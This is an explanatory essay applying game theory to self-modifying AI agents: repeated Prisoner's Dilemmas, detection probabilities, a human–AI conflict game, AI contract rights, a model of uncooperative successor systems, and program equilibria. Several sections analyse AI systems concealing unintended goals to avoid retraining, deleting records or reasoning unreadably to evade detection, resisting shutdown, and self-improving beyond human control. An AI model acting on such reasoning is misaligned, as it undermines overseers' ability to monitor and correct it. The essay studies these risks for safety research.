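# How self-modifying AI agents could stay in cooperative equilibria with humans and other agents

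## Self-modifying agents, games and cooperative equilibria

A self-modifying AI agent pursues tasks on its own and can change what determines its later behaviour. It might retrain its own model, rewrite its notes, write new tools, or design its successor. People and other AI agents may have good reason to rely on the current version of such an agent, but much less reason to rely on the next one. One response draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is to look for arrangements that an agent would have reason to keep even after it has changed. In game theory, an equilibrium is an arrangement that nobody gains by leaving, and some equilibria are cooperative.

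### Agents and their changeable parts

An agent receives information about its surroundings, acts, and gets some kind of feedback. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) formally describes an environment that includes the user as well as things like a computer's command line, and that the agent sees only in part. An observation is what the agent sees at a given moment, and its policy gives the probability of each action it might take next. The policy is therefore a rule for how the agent acts in every situation it may observe, including situations that have never come up. A partner who has watched an agent behave well for a year has seen only a sample of its policy and has to guess at the rest.

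Many current agents have a large language model at their core, with other software around it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, whose experiments found that agents can become less safe by changing any of their parts, divide such an agent into four:

- the model, meaning the numerical weights of the neural network;
- the memory, where the agent keeps records of past tasks and lessons from them;
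- the tools, such as programs it can run or services it can call;
- the workflow, which fixes the order of steps and how several models or agents divide the work.

If θ stands for all four together, one round of change is

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what the agent observed and did on a task, r is the feedback it got, and f is the update rule that turns the old version into the new one. The next task starts from θ′, and the rule applies again. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that stores each conversation along with the customer's rating. Refunds tend to earn high ratings, the memory fills up with refunds that went well, and the agent begins to offer money back to customers who never asked for it. Nobody has touched its weights or its instructions, yet its policy is different.

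Researchers often call these systems "self-evolving", and some use the term strictly. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, require that some signal of success guides the changes, that the changes last beyond the current session, and that the agent decides when and what to change without a human approving each step. An agent that only stores every conversation does not meet the first requirement. Self-modification is a broader term for any change an agent makes to what determines its later behaviour (model weights, memory, tools, workflow, goals, or the design of a successor), whether or not the change is meant as an improvement. A successor is either the later version of the agent or a new agent that it builds. The broader term is useful because an agent's partner bears the consequences of its changes whether they are aimless or deliberate.

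Lin and colleagues also point out that θ can contain parts of the update rule f, so an agent may be able to rewrite the procedure by which it rewrites itself. Someone who has inspected both the agent and its update rule might then be able to predict the next version fairly well but little about the one after that.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Payoffs measure how much a player values an outcome for any reason, so they need not be selfish. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker slightly later came up with the story of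 two prisoners who are each offered a deal to confess.

Each player either cooperates or defects. The table uses the payoffs from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work in the 1980s, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names. Temptation (T) is 5, for defecting against a cooperator; reward (R) is 3, for mutual cooperation; punishment (P) is 1, for mutual defection; and sucker (S) is 0, for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

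If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the agent more either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when they could have had 3 by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) addresses this kind of trouble when it defines problems of cooperation as cases where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so.

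Agents with good goals can still fall into the trap, as an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows. Two AI agents provide a service together, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its half. The service is only as good as the worse half, so humanity cares only about the lower of the two levels. Each agent's score is that lower level plus a bonus: 4 points for the agent that chose it, or 2 each if they tie. When both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10, but then its partner does better by going down to 5. The undercutting continues until both agents choose 0 and score 2, which is the only equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels brings the agents' goals as close to humanity's as one likes without changing this result.

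### Repetition and grim trigger

Cooperation becomes possible when the same players expect to meet again. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away counts δ² as much, and so on. We can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round, and the mathematics is the same.

Now suppose both players follow a policy called grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection, defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1−δ). An agent that defects gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

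R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. With δ at 0.3, the figures are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the agent does better by defecting at once. When δ is below 0.5, no policy can sustain cooperation in every round, because permanent defection is already the worst punishment a partner can impose in this game. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once a player has defected and each expects the other to keep defecting, defecting is each player's best reply.

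The change at the threshold is abrupt. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below one half, and lasting cooperation becomes possible at one half. Conitzer and Oesterheld see this sort of brittleness as a weakness of repetition as a general solution. They cite simulations of players on a social network in which a gradual change in conditions made the whole group suddenly stop cooperating.

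The calculation also depends on generous assumptions. Each player detects every defection immediately and with certainty, neither defects by mistake, and there is no known last round. Mistakes matter because under grim trigger a single defection ends cooperation permanently. If both players knew that round 100 was the last, they would defect in it because no later round could punish them. Their choices in round 99 would then have no effect on round 100, so they would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

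### The folk theorem

Permanent mutual cooperation is one of a great many equilibria of the repeated game. The folk theorem describes them. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, any combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, provided that each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it and the players are patient enough. The proof generalises grim trigger. Everyone follows the agreed pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimum from then on.

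In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player whose partner always defects can get no more than P. So any achievable pattern that gives both players an average above 1 is an equilibrium for patient players, including some that look like exploitation. Suppose A cooperates in every round while B cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, and any departure from this brings permanent defection. A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. With δ at 0.9, A's payoffs from the first round onward are worth about 15.8, while the most A could get by deviating is 14, so A does better to keep cooperating. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate.

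A cooperative equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that is better for all parties than mutual non-cooperation and that no party gains by leaving on its own. The lopsided arrangement between A and B qualifies. The definition sets only a minimum for each party's share, so a human in a cooperative equilibrium with an AI agent could still get a poor share of what the two produce.

### Choosing among equilibria

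When a game has several equilibria, knowing that players will reach one of them isn't enough to predict which one. The stag hunt, a coordination game named after a passage in Rousseau, is a simple example. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0.

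Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but if a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability x, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4x and hunting hare has a certain payoff of 3, so stag is the better choice only if x is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, will hunt hare, which is why game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant". Two hunters who agree on the best outcome can therefore end up in the worse equilibrium because neither is confident enough that the other will hunt stag.

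The problem gets worse when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each may then play its part in the equilibrium that slightly favours it, with a combined result that is not an equilibrium and does little good for anyone. This can happen with the pattern between A and B. Suppose each player thinks it is B, the one who may defect in even rounds. Each is then following a policy from a good equilibrium, but the two equilibria are different. They both cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. Each sees a breach of the pattern it expected and defects forever after. With δ at 0.9, they get 12 each, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

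Equilibrium selection is the process by which parties settle on one of several possible equilibria. Conventions, conversation and law help humans do this. In the experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld review, standard learning algorithms left to themselves in repeated games tended to end up at mutual defection, even though better equilibria were available.

### What self-modification adds

All of these calculations assume that each player has a fixed set of options, a fixed δ and fixed payoffs. An agent that can modify itself can change many of these things. It can replace its policy, so that a partner who relied on it to play grim trigger now faces a different strategy. It can acquire abilities that raise its fallback payoff, which is what it gets if cooperation ends (P in the Prisoner's Dilemma). It can become more or less patient, and a drop in δ from 0.8 to 0.4 is enough to end the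 cooperation that grim trigger sustained. It can also change what it values, which changes its payoffs.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss how games between AI agents may differ from games between people. Agents may read one another's source code and shape their own memories, for instance by not recording something that would put them at a disadvantage if they knew it. They may also choose their future preferences. An agent with preferences U_t might give itself different preferences U_t+1 for the next period because it expects a self with those preferences to do better by the standard of U_t. Hadfield and Koh compare this to bargaining, where it can help to send a representative who is less desperate for a deal than oneself. If everyone does this, the representatives may fail to agree and the gains from a deal disappear.

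An equilibrium that includes a self-modifying agent lasts only if the agent cannot gain by changing either its actions or itself. For example, an agent that would lose by defecting today might gain by first making itself less dependent on its partner and then defecting. An agent could also modify itself to support cooperation, by becoming more patient or averse to cheating, if its partners were able to see that it had done so.

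Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation in general depends on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. Cooperation with agents that can modify themselves has more specific requirements. It must remain beneficial for each new version of the agent and for its partners. Partners must be able to predict what the agent will do, which for humans depends on how well they can monitor it. The properties that make the agent cooperate must survive self-modification, so no version should have a motive to leave them out of the next. The parties also need a way to agree on new terms when something happens that the old ones did not cover.

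## When cooperation pays for an agent that can change itself

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, but only if the partner sees every defection. Many of the ways an AI agent could cheat a partner are hard to see, such as withholding some results of a joint project or using a client's data in ways it had agreed not to. Whether the agent gains more by cooperating then depends on the detection probability q (the chance that the partner notices a defection) and on several other quantities that a self-modifying agent can change.

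### When defection may go unnoticed

Suppose both players follow grim trigger as before, but the partner learns of a defection only through a signal, which arrives with probability q. If no signal arrives, the partner never finds out and keeps cooperating. It can't detect the defection from its own payoff, perhaps because the damage shows up late or looks like bad luck. The signal never arrives without a defection, and the agent knows q.

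An agent that always cooperates gets R/(1−δ). An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets T in that round. In all later rounds it gets P if the partner noticed and R if not, so in total it can expect

T + δ[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

T − R ≤ δq(R − P)/(1−δ)

The left side is the immediate gain from defecting. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance of detection times the value of all the later cooperation that the agent would forfeit. Solving for q gives

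q ≥ (1−δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P))

If an agent doesn't gain from defecting once, it doesn't gain from defecting repeatedly either, because it faces the same choice again after each unnoticed defection. When q = 1, the condition reduces to the earlier threshold for grim trigger.

With δ at 0.9, defecting gains the agent 2 at once. If it is caught, it loses 2 in every later round, a discounted total of 18, so a detection probability q of 2/18, or about 0.11, is enough to deter it. Suppose the agent then raises its own fallback payoff from 1 to 2.5, for instance by learning to do most of its partner's job. Losing the partner now lowers its payoff by only 0.5 a round, or 4.5 in total, and the q needed to deter it rises to about 0.44. If the actual q is 0.3, the agent had good reason to cooperate before the change. Afterwards, even though the partner behaves and monitors exactly as before, the agent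 can expect about 31.8 from defecting until it is caught, compared with 30 from cooperating.

At a fallback of about 2.78, only certain detection would sustain cooperation. Above that, no detection probability q is high enough, even though the agent still earns more per round by cooperating than by acting alone. Once the fallback exceeds R, the agent is better off without its partner, so no amount of patience helps either.

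Other self-changes affect other terms. The table shows the q each would require if we start from δ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs and change one term at a time.

| What the agent changes | Term | Required q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.11 |
| Gets better at exploiting a trusting partner | T rises from 5 to 7 | 0.22 |
| Specialises in work its partner has less use for | R falls from 3 to 2 | 0.33 |
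| Becomes more self-sufficient | P rises from 1 to 2.5 | 0.44 |
| Becomes less patient | δ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.67 |

An agent can also lower the actual q by deleting records or reasoning in a form that people can't read, or raise it by keeping better logs. A change in its goals can change every payoff at once.

The philosopher Cano argues in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment* that an AI system will cooperate stably only if it expects at least as much from cooperating as from deceiving, which is the general condition behind these calculations. Cano focuses mainly on systems that training has left with a goal their developers didn't intend. If a system that admits to such a goal can expect retraining or deletion, concealing the goal lowers the probability of that outcome from certainty to q. Harsher penalties for disclosed goals then make concealment more attractive.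 Cano proposes that developers treat a disclosure as a success of transparency and respond with temporary restrictions and more testing. But developers who find a dangerous goal will eventually want to remove it, and a system that can foresee this gains little from a mild first response. Cano also expects a deceptive system to stop complying when monitoring weakens or its capabilities grow, and self-modification could cause either.

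### The human–AI conflict game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the Prisoner's Dilemma to people and future AI systems about as capable as people. These AIs have goals somewhat different from ours and can plan around what others will do. They have some chance of escaping human control but can't count on winning a fight. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. The payoffs, with the humans' first, are a thousand times those of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

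| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

In this game, humans attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it totally, and an AI attacks by doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, as mutual defection is in the ordinary game.

Salib and Goldstein trace these payoffs to current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company has little reason to keep a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent if it can have one that overlaps by 80 percent, and the law will back the company if it switches the first one off. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and also to disable the police and the government, since they would side with the company. Neither side can safely stop at a limited strike,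 because the other could recover and retaliate. The company gets all the benefit of replacing the system, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help. It already expects humans to disable it if they can, so the penalties add nothing to what it stands to lose.

The result depends on the assumed payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and they choose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The most important assumption is that attacking a peaceful opponent yields a higher payoff than leaving it alone. If each side depended on the other so heavily that a successful attack was worth less than 3,000, peace would be an equilibrium without any change in the law. If only the humans depended on the AIs, however, the AIs would still do best by attacking,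 and the humans, expecting this, would attack too.

### Rights and contracts as incentives

Giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, could change the payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans can still make AIs work mainly for human ends, but an AI that obeys now gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI does better than the 1,000 it would get from mutual conflict, and the humans do better than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone, so both sides settle on this arrangement. A small change in the numbers would undo it. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide, so they could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Because whatever the AI gets under such a right comes out of the humans' share, the AI also has reason to doubt that they will keep honouring it.

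Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and the seller values them at 1. At a price of 3, both come out with 3. But if the buyer pays first, the seller can keep both the money and the goods, and if the seller delivers first, the buyer can keep both. Without a court, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they don't trade. If a court enforces the contract, a breach by either party leaves each with about 2, so both do better by keeping it.

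The proposal relies on ordinary deals rather than a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to attack each other. Such a contract would be worthless because the winner of a war could ignore the courts or abolish them. In an ordinary deal, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights stop the AI's owner or the government from taking that time back. The right to sue for damage matters because an offer from someone who could legally destroy the AI is closer to a threat.

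Each deal is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side's total from trading passes 5,000. On this reasoning, humans and AIs would both avoid attacking so that they could keep trading.

The argument holds only if the parties are quite patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed. However, if the discount factor δ is too low, no number of deals is enough. A payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1−δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At a δ of 0.9, it is worth 30. How patient the parties must be depends on how often they trade. With one deal a day, they must give next year at least 80 percent of the weight they give this year, and with one a week, about 97 percent.

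The model also sets an attacker's total payoff for the whole game at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if an AI that traded for years before attacking lost everything it had earned from trade. The example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix depends on this assumption. A round of trade is worth 4 and an attack is worth 10, so three rounds of trade beat an attack by 12 to 10. But an AI that could keep the 8 from its first two rounds and attack in the third would have 18. Without the assumption, only future deals give an AI a reason to stay peaceful.

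Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The game is then a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein point out, so each side's choice depends on how sure it is that the other will cooperate. If trade is worth just over 5,000, an AI has to be 99.9 percent sure of the humans' intentions before cooperating is the better choice. That threshold falls to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17 percent if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think the law could supply some of this confidence. Humans would give up something valuable by granting rights early, while they could still dominate AI systems, and that would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

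There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most of the country-level studies they cite also find that economic ties reduce conflict. In all these cases, neither side could copy itself or multiply its abilities within a few months.

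### More than two players

The conflict game treats humans as one player and AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein borrow this simplification from models of war between states, and suggest that it may fit AIs quite well, because copies of one system that share the same goals might act as a single agent. It fits humans less well. If twenty companies and governments could each start a conflict, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping the peace, the chance that all of them will is only 36 percent. That is too low for an AI to risk cooperating in the version of the stag hunt where trade is worth 6,000.

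One institution can spoil trade that benefits the rest of a society if it profits by seizing the trading partners' wealth. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. The king and the nobility could do little about it, and foreign merchants became wary of doing business with the Portuguese. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show why AIs would need protection from violence for their contracts to mean anything.

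Having more AIs could help or hurt cooperation with people. An AI that earned its income by trading with people would lose if another AI attacked them, so it might help prevent the attack. But if a system could make millions of copies that work together, people might face a far stronger opponent than the system they first traded with. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AIs a right to reproduce.

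Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, argue that trying to control AI forever is unworkable and likely to provoke the rebellion it is meant to prevent. They propose that humans gradually loosen control, as parents do, until they negotiate with the AI instead of constraining it. To describe equilibria between humans and advanced AI, they replace the Nash equilibrium with several less individualistic concepts, including the Berge equilibrium. In a Berge equilibrium, each player's payoff is as high as the other players' choices can make it, given that player's own choice. With two players, each maximises the other's payoff.

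In the conflict game, mutual peace is the only Berge equilibrium. If the humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs help the humans most by leaving them alone too, and vice versa. But each side has to give up a payoff of 5,000 and accept 3,000, and the definition of a Berge equilibrium includes no reason to do so. If an AI really cared how humans fared, its payoffs would be different, and peace might then be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If one side modified itself to care only about its own payoff, it could take 5,000 and leave the other with nothing.

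In a Berge equilibrium, the other players together do what is best for each player. With three or more players, this may be impossible. If an AI can give an hour of computing time to only one of two people, giving it to one isn't the best it can do for the other, so no Berge equilibrium exists.

### Whether promises would hold

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would keep their promises to AIs because breaking them would end a profitable trade. Foreign companies and non-citizens can't vote in most elections, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their contracts become worthless, since that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. They suggest that the same incentive might protect AIs.

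They also consider whether humans might grant AIs rights too early and be unable to take them back. They answer that after a serious attack by an AI, people would unite against the danger and AI rights would be unlikely to stand in the way. This is less reassuring to an AI. If people can cancel its rights in an emergency, it may expect to lose them in one, even if the emergency is a false alarm or an attack by an unrelated system. An AI that foresees this has less to gain from peace and more reason to make itself independent while it still can.

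The AI's own promises raise a further problem, because the agent may change between signing a contract and having to perform it. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI from another. Company law offers a partial model, since a company still owes its debts after replacing its managers. Mossakowski and Grass discuss a proposal by Leibo and colleagues to break legal personhood into separate parts, so that an AI could be bound by contracts and subject to penalties without also being protected from shutdown. Memory and some stability over time are important criteria on this view, but a self-modifying agent can alter both.

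If the law attached obligations to a registered entity and its assets, a successor could inherit the obligations along with the property. An agent could try to avoid this by moving its assets to a new system and leaving the obligations behind, so courts would need to be able to trace the systems it had built. Even then, the threat of losing assets would work only if the successor wanted to keep them, and would influence the present agent only if it cared what happened to its successor.

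This second condition also affects the discount factor. Suppose an agent with δ at 0.9 has a 30 percent chance each round of becoming a system with goals it doesn't share, and places no value on that system's payoffs. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the detection probability needed to keep it honest rises from 0.11 to about 0.59. Above a 44 percent chance of replacement per round, no detection probability is high enough. The result is the same whether the agent changes its own goals or its developer retrains it. A company that often replaces its models with ones that have different goals gives each model less reason to protect a good reputation.

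### When the AI no longer needs people

Trade keeps the peace only as long as both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, AIs could gain from human work even after they surpass people at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour would give up $500 by spending half an hour on her own taxes, so she does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant needs a full hour. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use all of its chips for something it valued more.

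The benefit of trading with people disappears if they use up the resource that the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, so an AI short of energy might do better to maintain the servers itself and take the power that people were using. Comparative advantage shows that trading can beat doing everything alone. In the repeated game, this means the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) can stay above the payoff for mutual defection (P). It doesn't show that trading beats taking the other party's resources by force, which depends on what the attacker would gain and lose.

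Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would make no difference if those AIs could easily defeat humanity and had nothing to gain from trade. They propose rights for the moderately powerful systems that come before. A self-improving agent might not stay moderately powerful for long, and the prospect of it becoming more powerful can cause a conflict while the two sides are still evenly matched.

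Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs compete for a fixed stock of resources, a war would destroy 20 percent of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 percent of the stock to each side, and both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. To extend the example, suppose the AI is going to improve itself until its chance of winning is 90 percent. War will then be worth 72 percent to the AI and 8 percent to humans. A peaceful division will still be possible, but the AI won't accept less than 72 percent, so humans will get at most 28 percent, which is less than the 40 percent they can expect if they fight now. Unless the AI can convince them that it won't make the change or won't use its new advantage, they have a reason to attack at once.

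Salib and Goldstein call this dynamic a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. They argue that contract rights avoid it because trade creates new wealth. In the example, if we ignore what humans would earn in the meantime, trade would have to increase the total by about 43 percent before the humans' 28 percent was worth as much as fighting now. Trade could achieve this if wealth grew fast enough, but the required increase would be larger if the AI gained power faster.

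Their other answer is to restrict self-modification. They oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves or a broad right to privacy, and suggest that AIs could keep their contracts and property only by accepting certain duties. An AI might be allowed to improve its capabilities only under human oversight, and might have to log how it used its computing power and hand over copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, because it might cause no immediate harm. People could also discourage an attack with an off-switch that worked some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were defeated.

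These additions are sensible, but they make the proposal depend on monitoring. An AI that can secretly rewrite itself can evade the duties, and its incentives are also the most likely to change. Salib and Goldstein also recognise that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become overwhelmingly powerful. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model conflict is practically certain without them. If people could control such systems for some time without granting rights, letting AIs accumulate wealth would look much less attractive.

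### Cooperative and uncooperative successors

In all these games, an agent compares payoffs and decides whether to cooperate. AI could also become less cooperative without any such decision, through small failures in building each new generation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a mathematical model of this process in 2026. The model divides the work AI does to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Work counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that behave the same way. The division is by task, so the same system can do both kinds of work.

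Uncooperative work grows in two ways. Some of it reproduces itself, and some "leaks" from people and cooperative systems that build an uncooperative tendency into a successor by mistake. Detection and repair remove part of both. Let u be the uncooperative share of AI work, k the leakage rate, g the rate at which uncooperative work reproduces relative to cooperative work, and c the share of misbehaviour that developers have both noticed and fixed. Once AI does nearly all the work, the amount of new uncooperative work is proportional to

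(1 − c)[k(1 − u) + gu]

and u moves towards the share of all new work that this makes up. There is no leakage in the other direction, on the assumption that mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative. Noticing and fixing misbehaviour gets harder as automation spreads, and harder still as uncooperative systems work on evasion. The model measures time by the growth of AI work, so faster progress brings the same path forward without altering it.

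EleutherAI estimates that developers currently observe misbehaviour in about 2.5 percent of tasks and that this is half of all misbehaviour, so u is 5 percent. It sets k at about 6 percent, the value that would keep u steady today, and g at 1, so that neither kind of work has an advantage in reproducing. It also assumes that uncooperative work is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative work is at monitoring.

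With these central values, u rises to about 25 percent and stays there. It passes 10 percent when AI contributes about ten times as much as people to building new AI, which at current rates of growth would be about 1.4 years after the two contributions are equal. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10 percent as the start of high risk. Evasion accounts for much of the rise. If the share of misbehaviour that is both noticed and fixed stayed at today's level of about 28 percent, u would be about 16 percent under the same equations.

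The long-run share doesn't depend on where u starts. A very cooperative first generation delays the rise, but leakage and reproduction bring u to the same level in the end. Any one of these changes would keep it below 10 percent:

- about half as much leakage from AI work;
- uncooperative work that reproduces at less than 70 percent of the rate of cooperative work;
- about three times as much monitoring;
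- about six times the rate of fixing known problems.

Fixing problems faster can't by itself push u below about 8 percent, because developers can fix only the problems they have noticed. When EleutherAI varied seven of the parameters at random within plausible ranges, u stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of the runs. In the other runs, observed misbehaviour gave some warning, but every run that went well had a counterpart that went badly but looked almost the same to an observer.

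These percentages are rough, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Several parameters are little more than guesses, and the model assumes that all current misbehaviour can pass itself on, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, u would settle at around 1.5 percent. But the results get worse if leakage and reproduction rates fluctuate. With moderate fluctuation, u stays below 10 percent in only 25 to 29 percent of runs. The model also assumes that developers and governments don't respond as the situation deteriorates.

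The model contains no payoffs, so it can't show how much contracts or other incentives would help. Incentives that worked would probably change g, by giving the systems that design new AI a reason to prefer cooperative successors. They would do less to reduce leakage, because a system that passes on an uncooperative tendency by mistake isn't responding to an incentive.

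## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

If agents can discover a defection only after it has happened, the only deterrent is the threat of losing future cooperation. An agent that could read its partner's code beforehand would know what the partner was about to do and could respond in the same round. Cooperation could then be an equilibrium even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

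Game theorists model agents that can read each other's code by having each player submit a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing only their own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the wider field open-source game theory in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

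### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program, often called CliqueBot, compares its opponent's code with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the idea to R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s, and to Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, who later rediscovered it.

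Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one owner submits a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the new program gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz showed that programs like CliqueBot can sustain many other outcomes, so the owners are left to bargain over which one they want.

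CliqueBot stops cooperating with a copy of itself if the copy's code changes at all. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that even adding a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, makes the original defect against the edited version. Suppose two agents run CliqueBot and one corrects a spelling mistake in its code. The next time they meet, both defect because their code no longer matches, and each gets 1 instead of 3. A self-modifying agent that runs CliqueBot could keep cooperating with its partners only by never changing its code, or by getting all of them to make the same change at the same time.

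CliqueBot could instead carry a list of acceptable programs. But someone has to draw up the list in advance, so it can't include a successor that nobody has written yet. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expect a population of such programs to split into hostile cliques. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that crude comparisons of text can still be better than nothing for a program with little computing power for analysing its opponent.

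### FairBot and Löb's theorem

An agent's partner cares about what the agent's code does, regardless of how it is written. The partner could find out by running the code, but if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for the proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. If everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

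Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious, since each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. When Critch put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of them got it wrong at first.

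Let □X mean "Peano Arithmetic contains a proof of X", and let the arrow mean "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □X → X, then it proves X.

The condition is stronger than it looks. We would expect any statement that has a proof to be true, but Peano Arithmetic can prove this about its own proofs only for statements it can prove anyway.

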